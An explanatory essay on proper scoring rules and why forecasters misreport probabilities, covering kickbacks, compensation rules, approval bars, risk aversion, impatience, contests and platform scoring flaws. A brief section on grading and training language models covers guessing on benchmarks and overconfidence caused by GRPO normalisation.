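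A forecaster who believes p and reports r gives up (p − r)² in expected score. If he believes 0.5 and reports 0.6, he loses 0.01 and gains 0.04. He benefits from exaggerating to 0.6 as long as (0.6 − p)² is below 0.04, which holds for beliefs above 0.4 (at exactly 0.4 he is indifferent). So whenever his belief is at least 0.4, he reports 0.6 or more and the mayor rents the hall. If his beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a third of her bookings are mistakes according to his own beliefs. Compared with honest reporting, these mistakes raise her expected normalised loss by an average of 0.02 a day. The forecasts are still worth having, since without them she would always use the park, which would raise her loss by 0.08.

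A stricter proper score narrows the range of beliefs for which a forecaster gains by lying, but can't eliminate it. If the mayor quadruples the score, the forecaster exaggerates only when their belief is 0.5 or higher. But under any of the usual scores, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.599 loses almost nothing by saying 0.6, and the kickback stays the same size.

### Deducting the stake

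In Boutilier's remedy, the mayor pays the forecaster by the Brier score and deducts the kickback, 0.04, whenever she rents the hall. The kickback and the deduction cancel, so his total pay depends only on his score, and he again does best only by reporting honestly. The method also works if his stake depends on the weather, for instance if the owner pays a larger kickback on wet days. The mayor then deducts whatever the stake is worth, given her decision and the day's weather.

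Boutilier calls a payment of this kind a *compensation rule* and proves that it makes honesty best exactly when it equals a proper payment rule minus the forecaster's stake in the decision the user takes. Any proper rule will work, regardless of the stake.

The first rule Boutilier describes is more generous. It pays the forecaster the difference between what he would have gained from his favourite decision and what he gained from the mayor's. In this example he would receive 0.04 whenever she uses the park and nothing when she rents the hall. He ends up with 0.04 whatever he says, so he has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

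A deduction may also make him prefer to stay silent. If he thinks the mayor will rent the hall anyway, he will take part only if he expects to receive at least 0.04. A payment of 0.29 − (r − x)², less 0.04 if she rents, is just enough. If he reports honestly, his expected total, including the kickback, is 0.29 − p(1 − p), which is never below 0.04. The bigger the conflict of interest, the more it can cost to guarantee that he takes part. Boutilier therefore advises users to consult experts whose interests agree with theirs, whose stake is small, or whom they can require to give a forecast.

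The mayor might instead try to keep her bar secret. Suppose the forecaster thinks every bar from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A report of r then wins him the kickback with probability r, so he weighs 0.04r against (p − r)², and his best report is p + 0.02. He now misreports by less, but he does so at nearly every belief. Boutilier likewise concludes that secrecy reduces the incentive to misreport without eliminating it. With a deduction, she can keep her bar secret and he will still report honestly, as long as she promises to deduct his stake in whatever she decides and lets him check the decision afterwards.

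The deductions become expensive when there are several forecasters. In one kind of prediction market, forecasters take turns revising the current forecast and each pays the previous one, so the user pays only for the last report. Boutilier finds that this saving disappears when the forecasters have stakes. Even if they all have the same stake, the user's subsidy seems bound to grow in proportion to their number. However, Boutilier also cites work by Hanson and Oprea in which one trader's attempts to manipulate the forecast make it more accurate, because they give others a reason to take part.

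### When the user knows the stake only roughly

A compensation rule requires the user to know what each decision is worth to the forecaster, which seems demanding. Boutilier replies that the user can usually get a rough idea. The later version of his paper replaces the mayor with a company's strategy officer, who asks a division head how well a new product will sell. He writes that it would be "unheard of" for the officer to have no idea what the division head stands to gain.

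Suppose the mayor knows only that the kickback is between 0.03 and 0.05, and deducts 0.04. If the kickback is 0.05, the forecaster still gains 0.01 when she rents, so he exaggerates whenever his belief is between 0.5 and 0.6. If it is 0.03, he loses 0.01 when she rents, so he reports slightly less than 0.6 to prevent the booking whenever his belief is between 0.6 and 0.7. In either case, if his beliefs are evenly spread, the mayor's average extra loss is 0.005 a day, a quarter of what it was without the deduction.

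Boutilier's general bounds follow the same logic. If the user knows every stake to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. This limit falls to δ if all her estimates sit at the same relative position in their ranges, such as the midpoint. With the Brier penalty of (p − r)², his report stays within √(2δ) of his belief, or within √δ if she uses midpoints. Because of the square root, the mayor has to know the stake four times as precisely to halve the limit on how far he can misreport.

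As a misreport gets smaller, the harm it does shrinks even faster, because a small misreport can mislead only a user who was already nearly indifferent between the options. A misreport that crosses no threshold does no harm, so the score needs to be strict only near the thresholds, and strictest where a wrong decision would harm the user most. Boutilier proposes designing the convex curve this way, which would also limit what the user has to pay.

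### Raising the bar

The mayor can't always deduct the forecaster's reward from his pay. She may have no say in how the weather office pays its staff, or the reward may be his cousin's gratitude, which she can't easily charge him for. But if she knows what the reward is worth to him, she can leave his pay alone and require a higher probability before she acts.

Suppose she announces that she will rent the hall only if the forecaster reports 0.8 or more. If he believes 0.6, he gives up (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 by reporting 0.8, which is what the kickback is worth. If his belief is lower, he would give up more than he gains, so he tells the truth and she uses the park. If it is between 0.6 and 0.8, he gives up less than he gains, so he reports 0.8 and she rents the hall. If it is above 0.8, he gets the kickback by reporting honestly.

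| Belief | Report with the bar at 0.6 | Decision | Report with the bar at 0.8 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | park | 0.3 | park |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | hall, a mistake | 0.5 | park |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | hall | 0.8 | hall |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | hall | 0.9 | hall |

The mayor now rents the hall exactly when the forecaster's belief is 0.6 or higher, as she would if she knew what he believed. If his beliefs are spread evenly, he still misreports on 20% of days, as he did when the bar was 0.6. All of those earlier misreports led her to a wrong decision, but none do with the bar at 0.8.

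Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that this works under every strictly proper score. The user sets the bar for approval at the report where a forecaster who believes exactly her break-even probability would lose as much expected score by misreporting as the prize for approval is worth. Approving every report at or above the bar then sorts all beliefs correctly except the break-even belief itself, where she is indifferent. The expected score lost by reporting the bar is the gap, at the forecaster's belief, between the convex curve and its tangent at the bar. This loss shrinks as the belief rises towards the bar, so if it equals the prize at the break-even belief, it is larger than the prize for every lower belief and smaller for higher ones up to the bar.

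The right position for the bar depends on the score. Under the logarithmic score, with the same break-even probability of 0.6 and a prize of 0.04 on that score's scale, the bar should be at about 0.73. Its position doesn't depend on how common the different beliefs are, so the mayor doesn't need to know how often her forecaster expects rain. Lovén and Tarkoma contrast this with the reserve price in an auction, which a seller should set based on the distribution of buyers' valuations.

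The bar need not be a sudden jump from refusal to approval. In the example, the mayor could rent with probability (r − 0.6)²/0.04 on reports between 0.6 and 0.8, so that a report of 0.7 gives the forecaster a 25% chance. The expected kickback is then (r − 0.6)², and after subtracting the cost of misreporting he is left with

(r − 0.6)² − (r − p)² = (p − 0.6)(2r − p − 0.6).

If p is above 0.6, this rises with r, so he reports 0.8. If p is below 0.6, it is negative for every report in the range, so he reports honestly. But the rule must be steep somewhere, and Lovén and Tarkoma calculate the minimum steepness, which in this example is 10 percentage points of approval for each 0.01 in the report. A slightly gentler rule does little harm, since under the common scores the user's loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

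If the prize for approval is too large, the mayor can't set a bar that screens out forecasters whose belief is below 0.6. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.6 loses 0.16 in expected score by reporting 1. With a prize of 0.32, he would report 1 even if his belief were well below 0.6, and so pass any bar. The mayor can then approve only reports of 1, and only half of those, chosen at random, which reduces the expected prize to 0.16. Only forecasters who believe at least 0.6 then seek approval, but half of them are refused. Under the logarithmic score, there is a bar that works for any prize, because a false claim of certainty risks an infinite loss. A prize of 0.32 on that scale puts the bar at about 0.90.

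### What a false report is still good for

A dishonest report can therefore contain all the information that a particular user needs. The mayor would rent the hall whether the forecaster believes 0.65 or 0.75, and he hides only differences like this one, which don't affect her decision. Crawford and Sobel's adviser also withholds detail, but in that case the mayor would have liked to know more.

She can't have both correct decisions and honest reports without a deduction. Lovén and Tarkoma show that, under a smooth score, the only approval rules that keep every forecaster honest are those that ignore the report. This counts against Boutilier's suggestion that a user could get honest reports if her chance of acting rose smoothly with the report and the score were strict enough. In the example of the secret bar, the chance of approval rises in a gentle straight line, and the forecaster still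 adds 0.02 to the honest report. The mayor could subtract the 0.02, but a rule that approves in proportion to the report can't separate beliefs above 0.6 from those below.

Lovén and Tarkoma also show that any arrangement that makes honest reporting the best choice amounts to a proper score minus a charge equal to the prize, which is Boutilier's deduction. When a suitable bar exists, the charge makes the forecaster report honestly but doesn't improve the mayor's decisions.

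Other people may need the honest numbers. Suppose the forecast is public, and a farmer who takes precautions when the chance of rain is at least 0.75 hears a report of 0.8. If the forecaster's beliefs are calibrated and spread evenly, it rains on only about 70% of the days with that report, so the farmer's precautions on average aren't worth their cost. He can learn to read 0.8 as 0.7, but he still can't tell on which days the forecaster believed 0.78 and precautions were worthwhile. Averaging the reports of several forecasters doesn't help if they all exaggerate for the same reason, because their errors don't cancel. The mayor's bar is therefore perfect for her but not safe for every user.

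### Knowing the stake and keeping to the rule

The raised bar also depends on the mayor's estimate of the kickback, but it is less sensitive to errors in that estimate than the deduction is. Suppose again that she estimates 0.04 and the kickback is really 0.05. With the bar at 0.8, the forecaster exaggerates if (0.8 − p)² is below 0.05, so she rents when his belief is about 0.58 or higher. With the deduction and a bar of 0.6, she rents when it is 0.5 or higher. If the kickback is really 0.03, she rents from about 0.63 up with the raised bar and from 0.7 up with the deduction. The raised bar does better because a forecaster whose belief is near her threshold has to tell a large lie to reach the bar, and the penalty rises steeply when the lie is large. With the deduction, he needs only a tiny lie, so even a small error in her estimate can tempt him.

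She can't count on his record to correct her estimate quickly. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size. An exaggeration of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 days to detect, and one of 0.05 about four times as long. Some decisions also prevent anyone from testing the forecast, as when a company never launches the product whose sales the division head predicted.

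The mayor also has to keep to her rule when she would rather not. Suppose a forecaster who hasn't thought about any of this honestly reports 0.7. She believes him and would like to rent the hall, since 0.7 is above her threshold, but her rule requires the park. If she gives in and forecasters come to expect it, a report of 0.7 will be enough to get the hall, and everyone with a belief of 0.5 or higher will report at least that. If beliefs are evenly spread, the average belief behind a report of 0.7 is then 0.6, which leaves her indifferent between the hall and the park.

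## Does the forecaster want only a good expected score?

The mayor's forecaster misreported because he had a stake in her decision. He might still misreport without that stake, because a proper rule makes honesty best only for someone whose only aim is the best expected score. Such a person values every point equally, whatever the outcome and whenever the point is awarded. Many people, however, prefer a safe payment to a risky one, want their money soon, need it more in bad times than in good, and like to beat their colleagues.

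### Forecasters who dislike risk

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an investor who pays an analyst 100[1 − (r − x)²] for a forecast of whether a project will succeed, where r is the probability she reports and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The analyst believes the chance of success is 0.75. An honest report earns her 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 earns 75 either way. If she dislikes risk enough, she will choose the certain 75 over the higher average.

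With a milder dislike of risk, her best report lies in between. Suppose she values a payment at its square root, so that going from 0 to 25 means as much to her as going from 25 to 100. Leaving out a constant factor, she chooses r to maximise

0.75 √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.25 √(1 − r²),

which is highest at a report of about 0.69. The last column of the table gives the certain payment that she would value as much as the gamble.

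| Report | Payment if it succeeds | Payment if it fails | Average | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 | 79.5 |
| 0.69 | 90.39 | 52.39 | 80.89 | 79.9 |
| 0.50 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The misreport worsens her average score by only 0.36 and improves her score in the bad case by more than 8. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* that risk aversion leads to misreporting under all the common proper rules. For a yes-or-no event, a risk-averse forecaster reports a number between her belief and one half, and the more she dislikes risk, the closer her report is to one half.

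Paying a forecaster more doesn't necessarily bring her report closer to her belief. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller solve the case where the payment is logarithmic, with b dollars per unit of score, and the forecaster's dislike of risk, α, stays the same as she gets richer. She reports the odds she believes, raised to the power 1/(1 + αb). If αb is 1 and she believes the probability is 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1), she reports 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). Raising b moves her report closer to even odds. For the square-root analyst, multiplying all the payments by the same number doesn't change the report. So a mayor who raises the payments for the score to outweigh a kickback may make her forecaster exaggerate less but hedge more.

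With three or more outcomes, the distortion is harder to predict. In another example from Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, a forecaster believes three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65, and her best report for the first is about 0.35. Equal probabilities would each be one third, so she isn't simply pulling every number towards equality. They also show that a firm which treats such reports as the forecaster's true beliefs may approve a project when her beliefs about it are less favourable and reject it when they are more favourable.

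If the investor knows how the analyst values money, she can undo the distortion by changing the payment. For the square-root analyst, she squares the score and pays 100[1 − (r − x)²]². An honest report of 0.75 then earns 87.9 or 19.1, and the square roots of these payments are proportional to the original scores, so honesty is best again. If the investor doesn't know, her choice of payment rule is very limited. Liu and Saona consider all forecasters whose dislike of risk, like α above, doesn't change with wealth, and find the rules that keep every one of them honest. Apart from some freedom in how to treat claims of certainty, these rules either don't depend on the report or pay one amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and a smaller amount if it doesn't, so they can't reveal the forecaster's exact belief.

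### Paying with chances of a prize

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids the problem by allowing only two payments. The forecaster gets the larger prize if her loss is below a random number drawn independently of her report, and the smaller prize otherwise. If the loss is the Brier score and the random number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, her chance of the larger prize is 1 − (r − x)². The analyst who believes 0.75 has an 81.25% chance of the larger prize if she reports honestly and a 75% chance if she says 0.5. Since no report can guarantee her a payment between the two prizes, she prefers the report with the highest chance of the larger one, whatever her attitude to risk.

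This reasoning assumes that she combines the chances correctly and cares only about the total. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it on students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a student learned the chance that a randomly chosen urn was red rather than blue, for instance 8 in 10, and then reported how likely it was to be red. The experimenters therefore knew the honest report, which is almost never possible with forecasts of real events. These are a student's chances of winning the $8 prize when the urn is red with probability 0.8.

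| Report | If the urn is red | If the urn is blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

One group of students was told the chances for every report they considered, and that honesty would give them the best overall chance. They often reported something other than the probability they had just heard, and their errors leaned towards one half. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40% of reports were wrong with this explanation, and only 15% of students told the truth consistently. A second group was told nothing about the size of the incentives. Their reports were wrong much less often and didn't lean in any direction. A third group learned the chances gradually, from feedback after each round, and their accuracy fell from the second group's level to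 the first group's.

So the explanation itself made the reports worse. Dislike of risky payments can't be the reason, since this method removes its effect. Danz and colleagues consider that students may have wanted a decent chance of winning whichever urn it was, or had trouble combining the two chances. The lean towards one half disappeared when another group got a calculator that combined the chances for them, so difficulty with the arithmetic was at least part of the cause. Wrong reports were still common, though. The students also had little to lose, since saying 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowered their overall chance of winning by one percentage point, worth 8 cents.

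Danz and colleagues also ran a test without the forecasting task. They showed students the pairs of chances, told them how likely red was, and asked them to pick a pair. Most still didn't pick the pair with the best overall chance, and they again chose pairs nearer the middle of the table.

This lean can change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants heard nothing about the size of the incentives, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain the difference in entry, as in the original experiment. When participants knew the incentives, the gap in confidence disappeared from their reports. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the lean towards one half in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*,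 but they re-analysed Danz and colleagues' data, so their check doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way.

The students were most honest when they couldn't calculate what honesty would earn them. This suggests people often tell the truth by default, and that drawing attention to the payoffs can make them less honest. Keeping the details from participants is easy in an experiment that lasts about an hour, but a professional forecaster who gets a score every day will eventually work out the incentives, as the students with feedback began to do.

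### Is it worth doing the research?

When misreporting lowers the expected payment only slightly, learning more raises it only slightly too, so a forecaster may honestly report a guess she has put little work into. Suppose research would move an analyst's belief about a project from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, as news of the pitcher would move Alice's belief in Levinstein's example. If she is paid 1 − (r − x)², the research raises her expected payment by only 0.0625, so she won't do it if it costs her more than that.

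The investor could instead pay 1 if the outcome the analyst called more likely occurs, and nothing otherwise. The analyst then expects 0.5 without the research and 0.75 with it, so she will do it at any cost up to 0.25. Liu and Saona look for the rule that makes research worthwhile at the highest possible cost when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. They show that for a yes-or-no event, there is always a best rule whose payments depend only on the outcome and on whether the report is above or below the forecaster's initial belief. An honest report is then tied for best with every other report on the same side of that belief. The investor gets a better-informed analyst but learns only whether the news was good or bad, unless the analyst volunteers the exact number.

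### When money is worth more in one outcome

The analyst in the first example doesn't care which outcome occurs except through her payment. Suppose now that a forecaster values each unit of payment k times as much if the event occurs. Under the Brier score, she minimises

kp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

The derivative is −2kp(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r, which is zero when

r = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

The odds she reports are k times the odds she believes. The same formula holds for every strictly proper rule, because k only changes the weights on the two outcomes, and dividing those weights by their sum gives the probabilities of someone who believes r. If k is 2, a belief of 0.1 becomes a report of about 0.18, and a belief of one third becomes a report of one half.

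The value of k can differ from 1 because of what the forecaster owns. If her house is by the river, she may need money badly after a flood, so she overstates the chance of one. If her shares rise in value when it rains, extra money matters less to her on wet days, so she understates the chance of rain. In both cases she is using her score as a kind of insurance and wants nothing from the user. Paying her with chances of a prize doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, because the prize is also worth more to her in one outcome than in the other.

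Risk aversion fits the same formula. The square-root analyst gets a larger payment if the project succeeds, so an extra dollar is worth less to her in that case. At her best report, an extra dollar is worth about 0.76 times as much to her if the project succeeds as it is if the project fails, and putting k = 0.76 into the formula turns her belief of 0.75 into a report of 0.69. Unlike a homeowner's k, hers comes from the payment itself and approaches 1 as the payments become small compared with her wealth.

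A deeper difficulty is that k depends on the unit of payment. Seidenfeld (2021), in *Some strategic aspects of forecasting with strictly proper scoring rules*, imagines someone whose best report is 1/3 for each of three outcomes when her score is in dollars. She expects a dollar to buy two thirds of a euro in the first outcome, one euro in the second and two euros in the third. If her score is in euros, her best reports are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. It could be that she believes each outcome has probability 1/3 and values a dollar the same in all three, or that she believes the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and values a euro the same in all three. Both descriptions fit her choices equally well, so we can't tell from her bets and forecasts alone which numbers are her beliefs.

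Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, seeks only partial information about the forecaster's belief. In his example, a Democrat forecasts whether the Democratic candidate will win an election. The experimenter then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, either she wins a prize and the candidate's campaign receives a donation, or neither happens. In the second, exactly one of the two happens. The donation raises the candidate's chances, if only slightly.

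Suppose she believes the candidate has a 0.5 chance, the donation would raise it to 0.6, and the prize is worth 2 to her if the candidate wins and 1 otherwise. The prize is worth 1.6 to her on average if it comes with the donation and 1.5 if it comes alone. Each toss gives her a 0.5 chance of the prize and a 0.5 chance of the donation, so she prefers the toss that combines them. Someone whose k is below 1 prefers the other toss, and someone whose k is 1 is indifferent. The choice shows whether her forecast was above or below her belief, but not by how much. Tsakas points out that this matters when Democrats and Republicans report very different chances for the same candidate. They may believe different things, or both sides may be exaggerating, and an observer should worry more about a real difference in belief.

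### Forecasters who want to be right soon

A forecaster who prefers early rewards also has a k other than 1, if one outcome can settle the question sooner than the other. Suppose a player has won the first match of a best-of-three series and the remaining matches are even. Her chance of winning the series is 0.75, and she can win it in the second match, but her opponent can only win it in the third. If the forecaster values a payment after the second match 20% more than the same payment after the third, the forecaster's best report is 0.77.

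This example comes from *Time preference effects in forecasting*, where Hoga and Lehmann (2026) argue that the problem affects forecasts of wars, eruptions and new technologies. Someone who predicts a war by 2030 can be proved right next month, but someone who predicts no war has to wait until 2030. A forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell described the same problem in a comment on whether the United States government would sue one of three technology companies, which Sempere and Lawsen (2021) reproduce in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. He wrote that he would get many points if it sued, but that if it didn't, he would probably find out in five years, when he didn't expect to care anymore.

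Hoga and Lehmann looked for this bias in the records of Metaculus, which awards points as soon as a question is settled. They compared 775 questions with a fixed date, such as who would control the Senate after an election, with 798 questions that an event could settle early, such as whether the French president would dissolve parliament before the end of his term. They compared the two sets of answers from each of 202 forecasters who had answered many questions of both kinds, and weighted the answers to balance the topics.

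Forecasts were well calibrated on the questions with fixed dates, where events that happened 30% of the time got an average forecast of 32.9%. On the questions that could settle early, events that happened 30% of the time got an average forecast of 36.4%, and those that happened 70% of the time got about 79%.

The bias is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is surprisingly large. By the formula above, moving a forecast from 32.9% to 36.4% takes a k of about 1.2, and moving it from 70% to 79% takes about 1.6. Most of these forecasts looked less than a year ahead. Likely events tend to happen early, which would raise k, but few people value a point today 60% more than a point in a few months. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a mistaken belief could look the same as impatience, but they think this explanation unlikely because the bias reverses when the question asks whether something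 will *not* happen. The reversal rules out a general habit of answering "yes" too readily, but not a belief that dramatic events are more likely than they are, since someone who overestimates the chance of war also underestimates the chance of peace.

The remedy Hoga and Lehmann prefer is to ask about a fixed date and reward nobody until then. This is simple, but every forecaster has to wait, and for earthquakes or climate change the wait may be too long for the reward to matter. A platform could also make later rewards larger if it knew how impatient its members were.

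### A prize for the best score

In a contest, a forecaster's reward depends on how her score ranks against others. Suppose two forecasters predict one event, the better score wins a prize, and the first forecaster knows that her rival has said 0.7. She believes 0.6. If she reports 0.71, she wins if the event occurs, which she considers 60% likely. If she reports 0.6, or anything else below 0.7, she wins only if it doesn't occur, which she considers 40% likely. So she exaggerates, and reporting 1 gives her the same chance of winning as reporting 0.71.

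If her rival has the same belief and reasons the same way, each wants to report a slightly higher probability than the other, so both end up reporting 1. They then tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize, whereas either would win only 40% of the time by reporting anything lower. Sempere and Lawsen credit a 2007 paper by Lichtendahl and Winkler with proving, for two forecasters, that aiming for the top score changes what one should report.

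A forecaster competing with many others for a single prize can gain by reporting something different from them. Suppose 30 rivals all report a probability of 0 for an event that has a 10% chance. If she also reports 0, she splits the prize 31 ways, so her expected share is about 3%. If she reports anything above 0, she wins the whole prize whenever the event occurs, which is 10% of the time.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with 30 ordinary players and one perfect forecaster, who knows the true distribution behind each of five numerical questions. The top three win prizes. When the perfect forecaster answered honestly, she won a prize 13.5% of the time, little more than the 9.7% chance each player would have if luck alone decided. When she distorted her answers to two of the questions, this rose to 17.3%. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the forecasters most likely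 to finish in the top five were skilled ones who took their forecast nearest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly were less likely to finish in the top five than even unskilled ones, some of whom were lucky. Distorting a forecast lowers the expected score but makes the score more variable, which helps because only an unusually good score wins a prize. The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows, because luck then averages out.

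A contest can keep forecasters honest if it awards the prize by lottery. Sempere and Lawsen suggest giving forecasters more tickets for better scores, and Jens Witkowski and colleagues have designed contests on this principle. With two forecasters, for example, the first could win with probability

1/2 + (rival's Brier score − own Brier score)/2.

The first forecaster can't change her rival's score, so she does best by reporting honestly, which minimises her own expected score. In the example with a rival at 0.7, an honest report of 0.6 gives her a 50.5% chance of winning, and a report of 0.71 gives her 49.9%. The lottery removes the reason to exaggerate, but the difference is so small that she has little reason to work hard. Sempere and Lawsen note that a steeper reward for beating the crowd brings the original problem back.

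Concern for reputation can push forecasters away from their colleagues' views or toward them. A forecaster who hopes to become famous for a bold call has much the same incentive as one in a winner-take-all contest. But suppose a forecaster's office dismisses whoever has the worst score, and all her colleagues say 0.7. If she believes 0.6 and says so, she alone has the worst score whenever the event occurs, whereas saying 0.7 would always tie her with the others. Hoga and Lehmann mention both motives, citing Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 work on competition among forecasters. Both motives can be present in the same group, so the average report may look honest even when few individual reports are.

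### Faults in forecasting platforms

Even with a proper formula, the way a platform combines scores can spoil the incentive. Sempere and Lawsen found a striking case in 2021 on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. These platforms averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and otherwise the question stays open for the rest of the year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The early forecasts therefore count 26 times as much when the event occurs, so k is 26, and the best report for a belief of 10% is

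2.6 / (2.6 + 0.9) = 74%.

The effect is stronger when the question is longer and the event can only happen early. Sempere and Lawsen say that a forecaster with a belief of 1% should report 99.86% if the event can only happen on the first day of a two-year question. Their own formula gives about 88%, which is still far above 1%. Dividing the total score by the time the question was scheduled to be open, even if it closes early, fixes the problem. Metaculus already did this.

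They give the real example of a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date, where the forecasts started high, as expected from this incentive. They don't think forecasters exaggerated on purpose. People may learn from their scores which habits score well without knowing why, and those who happen to have these habits rise in the rankings. Good Judgment told them it already knew of the problem and had raised it during the US government's forecasting tournament, where other participants voted against a change. Its professional forecasters used a different platform with a proper scoring rule.

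Other faults lead forecasters to skip questions, answer too many or withhold what they know, without making them misreport a probability. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 can expect to lower it only by answering questions with a probability below 10% or above 90%, even if she knows the exact probability each time. If points accumulate instead, she gains by copying the crowd's forecast on every question. And when her rank depends on other people's mistakes, she has reason to keep what she knows to herself. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had begun to comment less for this reason, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. Sempere and Lawsen propose paying forecasters partly for the accuracy of the group's combined forecast, which gives them a reason to share. But the organisers then can't fix the total prize money in advance.

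### Grading and training language models

Tests of language models often give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that this teaches models to guess. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so a model scores higher by always answering. The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes it best to answer only when p is above t. Such a test is proper in the same sense as the loss of a user with a single threshold, and likewise reveals only which side of the threshold the probability is on.

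Developers can go further by having a model state probabilities and training it on a proper score. The training generates several responses to the same question, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from 2025. The model searched news articles published before a given date, then gave probabilities for events such as policy decisions. The training used 1,028 events, most of them forecast from several dates, and scored each forecast by the Brier score on its original scale from 0 to 2.

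| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo test | FutureX test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| The same, with the 2025 OpenForecaster training method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| The same, with the training by Ye and colleagues | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Before training, the model did little better on the first test than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Training brought it close to a much stronger model. To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues had each version make forecasts from the articles it had found and from those the other had found. Given the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better. Switching to the trained version's articles improved scores by only 0.01 to 0.02. So the model had mostly become better at turning evidence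 into probabilities, which is what a proper score should encourage.

They also found that a common step in training can undo the benefit. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Because the standard deviation depends on the outcome, dividing by it gives the scores a different weight in each outcome, just as they have for the forecaster whose money is worth k times as much if the event occurs.

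Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.8 and the model's reports are scattered closely around that number. The loss is (1 − r)² if the event occurs and r² if it doesn't, and near 0.8 the second changes four times as fast as the first from one report to the next. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the scores about four times as much weight when the event occurs, and with k = 4 the best report is 3.2/3.4, or 0.94. As the reports move up towards 0.94, k grows and the best report moves up again. In the experiments, training with this division made the models overconfident, and leaving it out avoided the problem. Training with it worsened their Brier and logarithmic scores but hardly changed how often their top answer was right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

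These results show how well a model's reports match the evidence, but not whether a trained model has a belief that differs from its report. Ye and colleagues didn't need to settle that, because they compared the reports with the probability that the evidence supported.

### Telling the motives apart

All these motives lead to misreports, but they differ in direction and in what should make them disappear.

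| Motive | Reports move towards | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of risk | one half | paying with chances of a prize |
| Trouble working out the incentives | one half | leaving out the details |
| Impatience | the outcome that can settle early | paying everyone on a fixed date |
| Money worth more in one outcome | that outcome | a reward with the same value in both |
| Hope of winning a contest | numbers that rivals haven't used | a lottery for the prize, or many more questions |
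| Fear of coming last | the numbers that rivals use | keeping individual scores private |

The direction of a bias is rarely enough to identify its cause. A lean towards one half could come from either of the first two motives, or from an honest forecaster who doubts her own judgment too much. The experiments of Danz and colleagues are convincing because they changed one thing at a time and the true probability was known, but they used students and small prizes, and included neither rivalry nor delay. The evidence for impatience comes from experienced forecasters predicting real events, whose true probabilities nobody knows. For contests, Sempere and Lawsen's calculations and simulations show that exaggerating gives a forecaster an advantage, but not how many people do it.

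Hoga and Lehmann call for a controlled experiment on impatience. A simple one could use an urn in which one ball in a hundred is red. Once a week for a year, an experimenter draws a ball and puts it back. The chance of drawing a red ball at least once is about 41%, and the experimenter tells the forecasters this before they report. The experimenter pays half of them as soon as a red ball appears, or at the end of the year if none does. The other half always wait until the end of the year. If only the first group reports more than 41%, impatience is the cause. If both groups do, the experimenter needs another explanation, and impatience may have had little to do with the high forecasts on Metaculus.

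## Does the report change what happens?

A forecaster who wants only a good expected score can still gain by misreporting if his report affects what happens. The theory of proper scoring rules normally excludes this case. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person who consults him can influence the event. This assumption is safe for rain, but less safe for a project that an unfavorable forecast may stop, or for a run on a bank whose customers read the forecast.

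A report on a project's chances can determine whether anyone tries it, and if nobody does, nobody learns whether the report was right. A report on the chance of a bank run can always be checked against what happens, but it can also make the run more or less likely.

### Nobody tests the forecast for a rejected project

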